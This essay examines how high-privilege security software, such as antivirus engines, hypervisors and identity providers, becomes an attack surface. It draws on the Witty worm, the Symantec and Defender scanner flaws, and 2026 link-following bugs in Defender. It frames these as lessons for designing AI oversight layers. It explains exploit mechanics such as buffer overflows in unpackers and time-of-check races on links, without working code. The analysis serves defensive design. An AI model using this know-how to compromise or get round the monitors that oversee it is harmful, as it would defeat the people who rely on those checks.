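# Security Products as Attack Surfaces: Antivirus Agents, Hypervisors and Identity Providers, and What Their Record Implies for AI Oversight

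## Why protective software needs high privilege

Protective software keeps other software safe. In an ordinary company, three kinds do most of this work. Endpoint agents are the antivirus and detection programs on each laptop and server. Hypervisors run several virtual machines on one physical computer and keep them apart. Identity providers check who a user is and confirm that identity to other services. All three hold high privilege, which means they can read, change or command far more than the programs they protect. An attacker who takes one over gains that privilege, and attackers have been doing this since at least 2004. Designers of AI oversight layers, the software that records, inspects, limits or stops what AI systems do, now face the same problem.

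In 2016, Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, found that an attacker could take over a computer running Symantec or Norton antivirus by emailing it a malformed file, even if nobody opened the message. Symantec's product intercepted and scanned everything the computer read or wrote, so it scanned the file on arrival. The scanner mishandled the file, which let the attacker's code run with the scanner's privilege. But a scanner that waited for the user to open the file, or that lacked the right to read it, would have protected the computer less well.

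### Modes and accounts

Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* describes the two modes in which a Windows computer's processor runs code. Ordinary applications run in user mode. Each has a private range of memory, so one application cannot alter another's data, and if one crashes the others keep running. The core of the operating system runs in kernel mode, along with many drivers, which are pieces of software that extend it. Everything in kernel mode shares a single range of memory, so a driver that writes to the wrong address can damage any part of the operating system, and a driver that crashes takes the whole machine down.

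*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains privilege with a single bit in the processor's state. Unless the bit is on, the hardware stops a program from changing the register that fixes which memory each program can reach. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, jumps to a planned entry point in the supervisor, the trusted program now called the kernel. Unprivileged code can therefore make a request of the supervisor but cannot choose which of the supervisor's instructions run. Protection then depends on the supervisor handling the request correctly.

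A program's privilege also depends on the account it runs under. The most powerful ordinary account is root on Unix-like systems and SYSTEM on Windows. Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account* lists SYSTEM's privileges, which include membership of the administrators' group, the right to debug other programs, the right to act as part of the operating system, and use of the computer's own credentials when connecting to other machines. SYSTEM also has the right to load drivers, which can run in kernel mode, so the two levels are less separate than their names suggest. Microsoft advises on the same page that most services do not need this much privilege.

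### What the products do with it

Security vendors say their products need high privilege. *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (2024), by Neil Watkiss of Sophos, describes the five kernel drivers that the company's endpoint agent installs on Windows. One starts early in the boot sequence and blocks drivers on a forbidden list. Two intercept file and process activity, and two intercept network traffic. For some events, the main driver suspends the activity until a Sophos service returns a decision. The agent also inserts its own code library into newly started programs to watch the calls they make to the operating system.

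That account comes from a vendor describing its own needs and may overstate them, but Microsoft, whose platform such drivers can crash, gives much the same reasons in *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024). A kernel driver sees the whole system. It can load before malicious software that hides in the boot process, and it can block an action that a program with less access could only report afterwards. It may be faster, although Microsoft thinks many kinds of data collection could move out of the kernel. It also resists tampering, even by an attacker who already has administrator rights. This last reason seems the hardest to design around, because an attacker could switch off an agent that ran at the attacker's own level. Microsoft also acknowledges that containment and recovery are weakest in the kernel, where code cannot fail and restart as an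 application does.

A hypervisor needs high privilege to do its job. *Security Recommendations for Deploying Hypervisors*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as software modules that virtualize hardware so that several virtual machines, or guests, can run on one physical host. Route Fifty's *NIST drafts guide for hypervisor security* (2014) lists its tasks: scheduling the virtual machines and isolating them from each other, carrying out certain privileged operations for them, and emulating the network and storage devices that their drivers expect. Emulation is hard to do safely because the guest chooses every byte of the commands that the hypervisor must handle. For example, when a guest's driver sends a command to a disk controller that does not physically exist, the hypervisor intercepts it, works out what a real controller would have done, and does the equivalent on the real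 storage. If the emulation code mishandles the command, code inside the guest may gain control of the host (a virtual machine escape), and therefore of all the other guests.

An identity provider controls access to other services without needing a kernel driver on users' laptops. When a user tries to open a payroll service, for example, the service redirects the browser to the provider. The provider checks the password and perhaps a second factor, then writes a token, a short statement that names the user, the intended service and the expiry time. It signs the token with a secret signing key. The payroll service checks the signature against the matching public key, checks the intended service and expiry time, and lets the user in. The token is close to what Saltzer and Schroeder called a "capability", an unforgeable ticket that the system accepts as incontestable proof of a right to access.

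The payroll service never receives the password and may not contact the provider about that particular login, so it relies entirely on the token's signature. The provider's privilege comes from other people's systems accepting the tokens it signs. Anyone who holds the signing key can create a token for any user of any service that trusts the key, and the service will accept it even when it is working correctly.

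### Four terms

NIST's *attack surface* defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Each file format that a scanner opens adds to the scanner's attack surface. Joxean Koret had spent a year attacking antivirus products when he gave the conference talk *Breaking Antivirus Software* (2014). He concluded that installing any software makes a computer a bit more vulnerable, and that installing a program that has the highest privileges, uses kernel drivers and examines everything the computer handles makes it much more vulnerable.

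NIST defines a *trusted computing base (TCB)* as the totality of protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce its security policy. In other words, it is everything whose failure can break the system's security. On a laptop, the TCB includes the processor, the kernel and, if an endpoint agent is installed, the agent's driver.

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. Norm Hardy introduced the phrase in *The Confused Deputy*, with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, which rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file,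 but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both its owner and its user, and had no way to state which it was using for a given write. The code was correct when written and became wrong, without being changed, when an administrator gave the compiler an extra permission. An endpoint agent is often in the same position, because it uses SYSTEM's authority on files whose names, contents and locations other people chose.

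A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone exploits or makes public before the vendor has a fix. Some of the antivirus flaws in Koret's 2014 slides were zero-days when he presented them.

### The reference monitor and the principles of 1975

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some legitimate user would turn hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the Air Force with a panel of experts, proposed the reference monitor, the idea that a mechanism checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. To be trustworthy, that mechanism must be impossible to tamper with, run on every reference, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

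Anderson's discussion of "tiger teams", the friendly attackers whom organizations hired to break into their systems, shows why the smallness condition matters. If a team gets in, the owner learns of a flaw, but if it fails, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure. Because attack exercises can never establish that a guard works in all cases, people have to be able to examine it exhaustively.

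Anderson then checked an existing operating system, Honeywell's GCOS III, against the conditions. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but not while the supervisor was working on the program's behalf, so the check was not always in force. If the supervisor itself is counted as the guard, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis. It was also vulnerable to tampering, since testers had already broken into it several times.

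Anderson reasoned in the study that if a system suspends its checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements for integrity and small size. An endpoint agent's kernel driver is one such program, and so is a hypervisor. Anderson considered putting the "security kernel" underneath a set of virtual machines as one of two ways to build a secure system.

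Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles because, they said, no one knew how to build a large system without flaws. Their list grew out of experience with Multics, an early multi-user system. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Saltzer had published five principles in 1974. Four of the eight matter most for protective software.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. This matters particularly for security because normal use does not include attempts at improper access, so it will not expose an unwanted way in. Somebody has to find it by reading the code line by line.

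Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and reduces the number of programs to audit.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a rule that denies access tends to let someone in and can go unnoticed. Conventional antivirus violates this principle because it lets everything run except what it recognizes as bad. Windows can instead be set to run only approved software and drivers, which is safer but much less convenient.

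Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held separately, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can compromise the system. One signing key that can produce a valid token for every customer clearly violates this principle.

Saltzer and Schroeder called these principles warnings, not absolute rules. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of the field while simplicity had "failed to thrive". This is unfortunate for protective software, because least privilege restrains a program only to the extent that its job is narrow, and an endpoint agent must be able to monitor all activity on a machine and stop any of it. An agent can formally satisfy the principle and still hold nearly every right on the machine, so its safety depends on its code being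 small and simple.

### Why the products outgrow the condition

An antivirus engine must handle many file formats. Koret's slides give 22 examples, from Zip and PDF to Windows icons. Parsing a file is also harder for a scanner than for the program the format was made for, because a PDF reader can reject a damaged file, while a scanner has to make sense of it in case the damage is an attack. Vendors have a commercial reason to add formats quickly, since customers, according to Koret, expect support for a new format as soon as somebody exploits it and may leave for a rival if it comes late. The engine may also run a suspicious program inside an emulator to find out what it would do, so the major products include emulators for several processors and for scripting languages such as JavaScript. Most engines run as root or SYSTEM, and vendors write nearly all of this code in C and C++ for speed,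 although a parsing mistake in those languages can let an attacker overwrite memory.

Hypervisors and identity providers grow for similar reasons. A hypervisor has to imitate whatever devices its customers' operating systems have drivers for. In a 2014 draft of its hypervisor security guide, NIST observed that different architectures leave trusted computing bases of different sizes, and that the size affects how easily anyone can provide assurance. When NIST revised the guide as *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms*, it had to cover several more ways of presenting devices to guests. Identity providers have to support multiple login protocols. Some business applications accept tokens in the older SAML format and others use OpenID Connect, so a provider that dropped either would lose the customers who depend on it.

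A vendor can keep the privileged part of a product small by running the file-parsing code with few rights and leaving only the blocking to a privileged component. Some modern designs do this. But when the parser itself runs with high privilege, every file format the vendor adds enlarges the trusted computing base.

### Reach and privilege: a worked example

In an example with invented figures, an attacker emails the same malicious file to all 10,000 of a company's machines. The flaw it exploits could be in a document viewer that 5% of the machines have, or the same flaw could be in an endpoint agent that runs as SYSTEM on every machine.

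| Invented figures | Document viewer | Endpoint agent |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with the software | 500 | 10,000 |
| Share on which the software processes the file | 10% (the user must open it) | 100% (the agent scans it on arrival) |
| Machines on which the attacker's code runs | 50 | 10,000 |
| Share on which that code gains SYSTEM | 20% (it needs a second flaw) | 100% (it has SYSTEM already) |
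| Machines under the attacker's full control | 10 | 10,000 |

The agent's flaw is a thousand times worse than the viewer's. The agent runs on 20 times as many machines, its flaw works without a user opening the file (a factor of 10), and it already has the privilege that an attacker would need a second flaw to gain through the viewer (a factor of 5). The factors of 10 and 5 are guesses. If every user opened the file and the second flaw always worked, the company would lose 500 machines through the viewer, and the agent's flaw would be 20 times worse.

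The table leaves out the attacks that the agent stops, which are the reason to install it. On these figures, one fully exploited flaw in the agent cancels the benefit of blocking a thousand such attacks on the viewer. The agent could still be worth running if attacks on applications are common and flaws in agents are rare, or if the vendor can send out a fix before anyone exploits the flaw. How rare those flaws are can't be calculated from these figures.

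Lowering an agent's privilege and reducing its exposure to attack are separate remedies that are easily confused. Suppose the vendor moves the agent's file parser into a process with an ordinary user's rights, so that the attacker again needs a second flaw to gain full control. If exploiting that flaw works one time in five, the number of fully controlled machines drops from 10,000 to 2,000. The attacker's code still runs on all 10,000, because the agent is still on every machine and still reads every file that arrives.

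## Antivirus scan engines: from the Witty worm to Symantec and Microsoft

In March 2004 a worm called Witty infected about 12,000 computers through their security software. The software came from Internet Security Systems (ISS), whose BlackICE and RealSecure products watched network traffic for signs of attack. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004), a study from the internet measurement group CAIDA, described it as the first widespread internet worm to attack a security product.

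### The Witty worm

The ISS products shared a parser that identified which application a network packet belonged to and then examined its contents. One routine handled ICQ, an instant-messaging service. It treated any packet sent from port 4000 as a reply from an ICQ server and copied it into a buffer, a fixed-size stretch of memory, without ensuring that it would fit. A packet that was too long overwrote the memory beyond the buffer, which let the sender's code run. Programmers call this mistake a buffer overflow, and most of the flaws in this section are versions of it.

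*Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) reports that the security products ran their ICQ-handling routine whether or not any program on the computer was waiting for ICQ messages. Some products also analysed every packet on their network segment, so a packet addressed to a different machine could infect them. A computer that had never run ICQ was therefore vulnerable to an attack on ICQ handling only because a security product was installed on it.

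eEye Digital Security, a research company, found the flaw on 8 March. It announced the flaw together with ISS ten days later, when ISS also released corrected versions. The worm started spreading the next evening, at about 8:45 Pacific time. Shannon and Moore knew of no shorter interval between the announcement of a flaw and a worm that used it. Earlier worms had come weeks after the details were public, and many of their victims hardly knew what software they were running. Witty's victims had gone out and bought protection, and they still had only about a day to install the fix. Shannon and Moore concluded that a security model in which users patch their own machines was not viable.

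CAIDA could count the victims because it ran a "network telescope", a block of about 1/256 of all internet addresses with almost no real computers on it. A worm that picks its targets at random sends about one packet in 256 to the telescope. The telescope recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for a worm spreading at random from one computer, so whoever released Witty must have had a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled some. Kumar and colleagues later reconstructed the worm's random-number generator from the same traffic. They found that Witty first targeted machines at a US military base, and that its author's misuse of the generator made it skip about 10% of all internet addresses.

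The figure of 12,000 is uncertain. Shannon and Moore gave it as a maximum, because one machine can appear under several addresses over time. Kumar and colleagues put the number at more than 12,000 within 75 minutes. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the blog of the antivirus company F-Secure, thought it too low, since the worm wrecked many machines before they had sent much traffic and others were behind firewalls that may have kept their packets in. The objection is reasonable, because a network telescope counts only machines whose packets reach it. But the evidence for large infections inside companies consisted of unconfirmed reports, and Mikko offered no other total.

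Witty also destroyed data. After every 20,000 packets, it overwrote about 65 kilobytes at a random location on a randomly chosen disk, then resumed sending. It continued until the machine was rebooted or crashed permanently. Twelve hours after the start, half of the infected machines had stopped sending packets, which Shannon and Moore attributed mainly to crashes.

Witty had fewer machines to target than the 75,000 to 100,000 infected by SQL Slammer, an earlier worm that attacked Microsoft's database software. People who ran less common software had considered themselves fairly safe from worms, but Witty infected nearly all of its reachable targets in about 45 minutes.

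### Why a scanner unpacks and runs hostile files

The ISS parser read network packets, but an antivirus engine also reads files. Files create many more opportunities for the same kind of parsing error, particularly when they contain programs.

The oldest way to recognize a malicious program is to look for a known sequence of bytes in it. A packer defeats this method by compressing the program and attaching a small routine that restores the original in memory when the program starts. The packed file behaves like the original, but its bytes are different, so the scanner finds no match. The scanner can't treat every packed file as malicious, because developers also pack legitimate programs to make them smaller.

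Antivirus vendors handle packed programs in two ways, as Ormandy explained in his 2016 account of Symantec's flaws. They write dedicated unpackers to reverse the compression used by common packers. If the packer is rare or custom, they run the suspicious program in an emulator, which imitates a processor, until the program has unpacked itself. Ormandy called both methods hugely complicated and extremely hard to make safe.

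An unpacker has to rebuild a program's layout in memory from sizes and positions recorded in a file the attacker wrote, so it must check each of those numbers against the others. The engine also needs a separate unpacker for each packer, and sometimes for each version of it. Koret pointed out in his 2014 talk that an emulator also gives the attacker something close to a programming interface to the engine, because a program running in it can calculate and take different paths, while a malformed document is a fixed string of bytes.

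Operating systems have defences that make a buffer overflow harder to exploit. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) loads code at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker can't easily direct the processor to a useful piece of it. Data execution prevention (DEP) stops the processor from running anything stored as data. Koret found that various engines weakened these defences by switching DEP off while their emulator ran suspicious files, and by creating memory at fixed addresses that was both writable and executable.

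### What the auditors found

Koret began testing antivirus engines in the summer of 2013, at first for a few hours at a time. His main method was fuzzing, which meant feeding an engine large numbers of randomly altered valid files and looking at what made it crash. He had at most ten machines. He tested mostly the Linux versions, reasoning that the core of an engine is nearly always the same on every operating system.

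Koret reported flaws in 16 engines or products. He thought he had tested about 19, but said he didn't remember. In one early run, all seven engines tested had at least one fault. ClamAV, an open-source scanner, went into a near-endless loop on a malformed icon. F-Prot had overflows in four of its unpackers. BitDefender had what Koret called an "amazing number of bugs", and other companies, including F-Secure and G-Data, had built its engine into their own products.

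The total of 16 mixes serious flaws with minor ones, so it is weak evidence of how many products an attacker could have taken over. Some flaws only made the scanner hang or use up memory, and others required an existing account on the machine. Many of the crashes looked exploitable to Koret, but a crash does not show that an attack would work. The results still reflect poorly on the vendors, since one person with ten machines found this much and the vendors could have run the same tests before release.

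Several of Koret's findings had nothing to do with parsing files:

- Dr.Web, a Russian product, fetched its updates over an unencrypted connection and verified them with a simple checksum that anyone can recalculate. An attacker on the same local network could replace part of the engine with other code. Dr.Web later changed the procedure.
- Panda, BKAV, Kingsoft and Comodo loaded libraries without ASLR into other programs across the whole system. A flaw in a browser, for example, then became easier to exploit because the antivirus product had put code at a known address inside it.
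- Seven engines handled at least some "decompression bombs" badly. These are small archives that expand to an enormous size. Koret didn't consider this a big deal, but most products let the user open other files while the scanner is busy, so a bomb could occupy it while something worse got through.

The second finding is the most awkward for the vendors because the product made the programs it was supposed to protect less secure simply by being present in them. Even a flawless scan engine would not have helped.

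Koret also blamed the way customers and reviewers judge antivirus software. Engines still contained code for handling viruses and packers from the MS-DOS era, and he advised vendors to remove it and to ignore testing companies that asked them to detect such old malware. A vendor that follows this advice may score worse in a comparison, since the score doesn't reflect the reduction in risk.

Google's Project Zero reached similar results with far more computing power. In 2015 Ormandy applied Google's fuzzing methods to Kaspersky's antivirus and sent Kaspersky dozens of reports. They covered file scanning, network intrusion detection, inspection of encrypted web traffic and links to the browser. One flaw, which he described in detail, was in how the engine unpacked Thinstall containers, a format that wraps an application for easier distribution. A malformed container could overflow a buffer.

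Two mistakes made that overflow easy to exploit. Kaspersky had built the product without a compiler check that detects this kind of overwriting before it does harm, although Microsoft's compiler had offered the check since 2002 and enabled it by default. Kaspersky did use ASLR, but the engine also created executable memory at predictable addresses, so an attacker could still know where to find it, which ASLR is meant to prevent. Ormandy got his own code to run as SYSTEM. Kaspersky had fixed the flaw by early September, and Ormandy praised the company for "record breaking response times".

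Audits of different companies' antivirus engines have found flaws in the code for the same obscure formats. Koret had crashed BitDefender's engine a year earlier by altering a single byte in a Thinstall installer. He had also found overflows in F-Prot's code for two packers, Yoda's Protector and ASPack. Ormandy then found a flaw in Kaspersky's code for Yoda's Protector and another in Symantec's code for ASPack. The companies presumably made these mistakes independently. The formats are probably hard to parse safely, and so few people use them that nobody had looked closely at the code.

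Ormandy wrote in 2016 that Project Zero had published examples of such flaws in products from Comodo, ESET and FireEye too. Koret thought that reporting flaws privately achieved little. He pointed to earlier antivirus research by Sergio Alvarez and Feng Xue, and invited vendors to look at its dates and what had changed since.

### Symantec in 2016

Symantec's case most clearly shows how a small programming error can become a serious one. Symantec had written unpackers for a few older versions of ASPack, a commercial packer. A Windows program file has a field for how much memory the whole program will need once loaded, and a separate field for how much data each section contains. Symantec's unpacker reserved memory based on the first field, then copied data based on the second.

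In a well-formed file, a section is no larger than the declared total size. Suppose a file declares a total of 100 kilobytes but a section of 150. The unpacker reserves 100 kilobytes of memory, copies in 150, and overwrites the adjacent memory with the last 50. The attacker chooses both sizes and the data. Comparing the two sizes before copying would have prevented the overflow.

This mistake is common, but it was so dangerous here because of where Symantec ran the code. On Windows, the unpacker ran in the kernel, so the excess data landed in memory shared by the whole operating system. On Linux and macOS, it ran in an ordinary process, but as root. A driver may have to intercept the file, and a privileged process may have to open it, but decompressing it after that is just arithmetic on bytes, which requires neither kernel access nor root.

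Symantec's filter driver passed every arriving file to the unpacker, so an attack could work without anyone opening the file. Ormandy therefore called the flaw "wormable", meaning a program could use it to spread from machine to machine without anyone's help, as Witty had. He thought an attacker could easily take over all of a company's computers, and told network administrators to consider that risk when deciding whether to deploy antivirus.

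A second flaw was in the code that read PowerPoint files. This code cached recently read data to save time, and certain combinations of record sizes could misalign the cache. The code then wrongly rounded a length up and read more data into a buffer than the buffer could hold.

At first this flaw seemed less serious, because the vulnerable code ran only when the product's heuristics, which test for suspicious features rather than known byte sequences, were set to "Aggressive", and the default was "Automatic". But the automatic setting also ran the aggressive tests on files that looked suspicious. Ormandy searched a collection of PowerPoint files for some that triggered these tests and copied the responsible component into his test file. The exploit then worked every time in the default configuration and gave him SYSTEM privileges on Windows. Examining suspicious files more thoroughly is sensible,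 but in this engine it let a file's author choose to have the file processed by the flawed code.

Symantec used the same core engine in everything it sold. The affected products included Norton for home users, Endpoint Protection for companies, and the scanners for mail servers and SharePoint document servers, on every operating system they supported. Sharing an engine has an advantage, because one patch fixes all the products. But some of them could not update automatically, so administrators had to install the patch themselves. Until they did, every Symantec product in the company had the same vulnerability, including the scanner that checked mail before it reached the laptops.

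The last problem required no research skill to find. Symantec had built parts of its engine from open-source libraries for unpacking archives, and it hadn't updated them for at least seven years. Other people had meanwhile published dozens of vulnerabilities in those libraries, some with working exploits. An attacker could have read the public lists and tried each entry against Symantec's engine. The company confirmed that it had fallen behind on the updates.

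If Symantec had run the unpacker with few rights, the missing comparison would still have been a bug, but the ASPack overflow would have given an attacker a foothold only in a restricted process. Ormandy and Koret both expected parsers to go on having flaws, so their advice to vendors was mostly about where to run such code.

### Microsoft's engine in 2017

Microsoft's scanner had the same weakness a year later. On 6 May 2017, Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a flaw (CVE-2017-0290) in the Malware Protection Engine, the scanning component of Windows Defender and several of Microsoft's business products. Microsoft (2017) stated in its advisory that an attacker who exploited the flaw could run code as SYSTEM and take control of the computer.

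The flaw was in NScript, the part of the engine that evaluates anything that looks like JavaScript. Attackers disguise scripts much as they pack programs, so a scanner may have to run part of a script to find out what it does. Web browsers also run untrusted JavaScript, but the major ones do so in a sandbox, a process that the operating system prevents from accessing most of the computer. Microsoft's engine ran its interpreter as SYSTEM with no sandbox, according to *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017) by CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions. This difference is a large part of the answer to Koret's 2014 question of why browsers were harder to exploit than security products.

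With real-time protection on, the engine scanned files as they arrived, so an attacker could attack it with a malicious file sent by email, even if nobody read the message, or through a website the user viewed. An attacker could also take over a web server by uploading a malicious file to a site that accepted uploads, because the engine on the server would scan it. Turning real-time protection off only delayed the attack until the next scheduled scan.

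Microsoft released a fix on 8 May, two days after the discovery. Its products downloaded the new engine automatically, normally within 48 hours, so most users and administrators had nothing to do. ISS's customers were in a much worse position in 2004, because they had to learn of the flaw and install the fix before somebody could write a worm.

The engine still had critical flaws after the quick correction. According to Pwnie Awards' *The 2017 Pwnie Nominee For Best Client-Side Bug* (2017), a nomination for a prize that security researchers give one another, Ormandy adapted the engine to run on Linux, and he and his colleagues then found more critical flaws in its parsing of program files, its emulation of Intel-type processors and, again, its JavaScript interpreter. The nomination listed five vulnerability identifiers in all.

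### Flaws that researchers showed and flaws that attackers used

Of these flaws, only the one in ISS's parser is known to have been exploited in a documented attack. Koret and Project Zero showed what an attacker could do, in the best cases with working exploits that ran code as SYSTEM or root, but they did not report that anyone else had done it. In October 2018 Microsoft wrote that it had seen no attacks on Defender in the wild, though that covers only attacks it had noticed by then.

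There is some evidence that attackers were interested in antivirus flaws. Ormandy reproduced part of a price list, published by WikiLeaks, that offered antivirus exploits, and he took it as strong evidence of an active black market. The list shows that somebody expected buyers, but not whether any buyer used the exploits or against whom. Koret mentioned that a Russian researcher had written a ready-made exploit for Dr.Web's update flaw, which shows that the flaw was usable but is not evidence that attackers used it.

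The lack of recorded attacks probably offers some reassurance about worms. Worms are conspicuous, and if someone had released one for the Symantec flaw, network telescope operators and mail administrators would have noticed within the hour. The lack of records offers much less reassurance about an attacker who sends one file to one person, because the exploit runs inside the program that would normally raise the alarm and has enough privilege to silence it. Shannon and Moore had made a related point about Witty, that any flaw a worm can use is also open to a far stealthier kind of attack.

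There are less worrying explanations too. Attackers may have had easier methods, such as sending a document and persuading someone to open it. An exploit for one vendor's engine fails against a target who uses another's, so an attacker would first have to find out which product the target had. Project Zero published details of the flaws it found in Kaspersky and Symantec products only after the vendors had fixed them, though Koret showed some of the flaws he found before they were fixed. The record up to 2018 doesn't show whether attackers seldom used antivirus flaws or used them carefully against a few people.

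### The Defender sandbox

Ormandy ended his 2015 post on Kaspersky by asking vendors to move their unpackers, emulators and parsers into sandboxes. Koret had given similar advice the year before, and knew of three products that isolated dangerous code in roughly this way. In October 2018, Microsoft announced that Defender could run in a sandbox and called it the first complete antivirus product to do so.

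Microsoft divided the engine into two processes. The privileged process still runs as SYSTEM, has access to the computer's files, memory and events, and carries out any action against malware. The content process runs in a sandbox with few rights and does the riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted input and opening archives. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Windows Defender's Sandbox* pointed out that an attacker who takes over the content process with a malformed file needs a second flaw to get out of the sandbox.

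Sandboxing the scanner took a lot of work, mainly because a scanner is involved in nearly everything a computer does. Each exchange between the two processes takes time, and a file may have to wait for the result. Passing entire files across would have been slow, so Microsoft let the content process request only the parts it needed. Microsoft rejected the obvious shortcut of passing a handle, the reference through which a program uses an open file, because in many situations it had no handle it could share without also giving the sandbox significant privileges.

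Both processes also need the large set of detection data. Microsoft keeps most of it in files that both can read from memory but neither can change while running, which avoids a second copy and stops one process from corrupting the other's data. The two processes must never wait for each other at the same time, and the content process's own activity must not trigger new scans. Microsoft also wanted to turn the sandbox on or off on each machine, so all the scanning code had to work with or without it and could never assume that it had high privilege. Microsoft published no figures for the effort or for the effect on speed.

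When Defender disinfects a program, it rewrites the file to try to restore it to its state before the infection. Microsoft kept this operation in the privileged process because an attacker who had taken over the content process could otherwise have used it to alter programs at will. The decision makes sense, but it left a complicated and powerful operation outside the sandbox, and in 2026 Defender's clean-up routine was the weak point.

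An attacker who controlled the sandboxed content process could presumably still make it report that a malicious file is clean. The sandbox would contain the compromised process, but the scanner would no longer protect the computer against that attacker's files.

A protection like this is worth much less if few machines use it. When Microsoft announced the sandbox, it was gradually enabling it for Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions of Windows, and planned to make it broadly available later. The Hacker News (2018) reported that the sandbox was off by default, so everyone else had to turn it on.

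Defender's sandbox may still be off by default. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation included instructions for enabling it by changing a setting and restarting the computer, which suggests that it was not already running. The documentation did not state the default. The setting's name contains "force", and Microsoft had designed the engine to decide at runtime whether to use the sandbox, so Microsoft may have turned it on for some machines without any action by their owners. Where the sandbox is off, according to the same documentation, Defender scans file contents inside the privileged process, the arrangement that made the 2017 flaw so serious.

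## Microsoft Defender in 2026: when the clean-up routine is the weakness

In 2018, Microsoft split Defender into a sandboxed process that parses hostile files and a process that runs as SYSTEM and repairs or removes them. Between April and September 2026, a researcher who goes by Nightmare Eclipse and Chaotic Eclipse published exploit code for a series of flaws in the privileged process. Microsoft gave five of them identifiers and classified none of those as memory corruption. In the most instructive cases, an ordinary user got Defender to change a file the user had no right to change.

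### Checking one file and writing to another

Suppose Defender finds malware in a folder that belongs to an ordinary user and decides to write a file back to that folder. If the programmers have been careless, the following can happen:

1. Defender looks up the file by name and checks its location. The name leads to the user's own folder, where a write can do no harm.
2. The user changes what the name leads to. Windows supports links, which are entries in the file system that redirect one name to another place, and ordinary users can create some kinds of link in their own folders.
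3. Defender writes to the same name. Windows follows the link to a protected system file, sees that the request comes from SYSTEM, and allows it.

If Windows runs the protected file with high privilege, a user who controls the file's contents can take over the computer.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, because the result depends on whether the user makes the switch between the check and the write. A related term for the same error is "link following", which stack.watch's *Microsoft Defender Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) defines as opening a file by name without making sure that the name doesn't lead through a link to something unintended.

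Defender is also a confused deputy here, like the compiler in Hardy's story. Hardy's user named the billing file directly, so a check on the name would have caught it. Defender's user supplies a harmless name, waits for it to pass the check, and then changes where it points. Windows checks the final write against SYSTEM's permissions rather than the user's, and SYSTEM may write almost anywhere.

ASLR and DEP do not stop this attack, because the attacker does not need to run code inside Defender. Rewriting Defender in a language that prevents buffer overflows would not fix the flaw either.

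The need to win a race protects the computer less than one might expect, because the attacker can usually try again. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the attacker makes ten attempts a second (both figures are invented), the chance that all 3,000 attempts in five minutes fail is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Repeated attempts could trigger many alerts, though, if each one requires Defender to find malware.

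The error is much older than these cases and is number 59 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of programming mistake. Antivirus software is particularly prone to it because, as IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Defender, nuovo zero-day ShieldCrash buca anche la patch di settembre* points out, an antivirus program has to open files that belong to different users. Many privileged services can keep to folders that ordinary users cannot touch, but an antivirus program has to work in folders that an attacker controls. The attacker can also choose when it does so by putting a recognizably malicious file there.

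### Six months of flaws

The table lists the five flaws to which Microsoft assigned identifiers. Defender has two main parts that Microsoft updates separately. The "engine" scans, detects and cleans, while the "platform" is the set of programs and drivers around it.

| Name and identifier | Kind of flaw | Exploit public | First fixed version | Date of Microsoft's notice of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
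| BlueHammer, CVE-2026-33825 | Access control too coarse | 3 April | Platform 4.18.26030.3011 | 14 April |
| RedSun, CVE-2026-41091 | Link following | By 16 April | Engine 1.1.26040.8 | 19 May |
| UnDefend, CVE-2026-45498 | Denial of service | By 16 April | Platform 4.18.26040.7 | 19 May |
| RoguePlanet, CVE-2026-50656 | Link following | By 10 June | Engine 1.1.26060.3008 | 8 July |
| ShieldBreak, CVE-2026-69414 | Improper access control | By 14 August | Engine 1.1.26080.3 | 3 September |

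All of them except UnDefend could give an attacker SYSTEM privileges, and Microsoft scored those four at 7.8 out of 10 for severity. The attacker must first be able to run code on the machine as an ordinary user. That makes these flaws less dangerous than the Symantec flaw of 2016 or the Defender flaw of 2017, which an attacker could exploit with an email that nobody opened. But attackers often start with an ordinary user's account, for example after stealing a password, and then look for a way to gain higher privileges.

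BlueHammer lay in Defender's update process, not its clean-up routine, according to Cyderes and Fortra, two security companies that analysed the exploit. Fortra reported that the exploit chained together several legitimate Windows components and made trusted features expose sensitive system information. Microsoft (2026) did not identify the faulty routine in its advisory, but it fixed the flaw in Defender's platform, not in the engine, which does the cleaning. This fits the two analyses but doesn't prove them right, because the platform includes Defender's main service, which has many other jobs.

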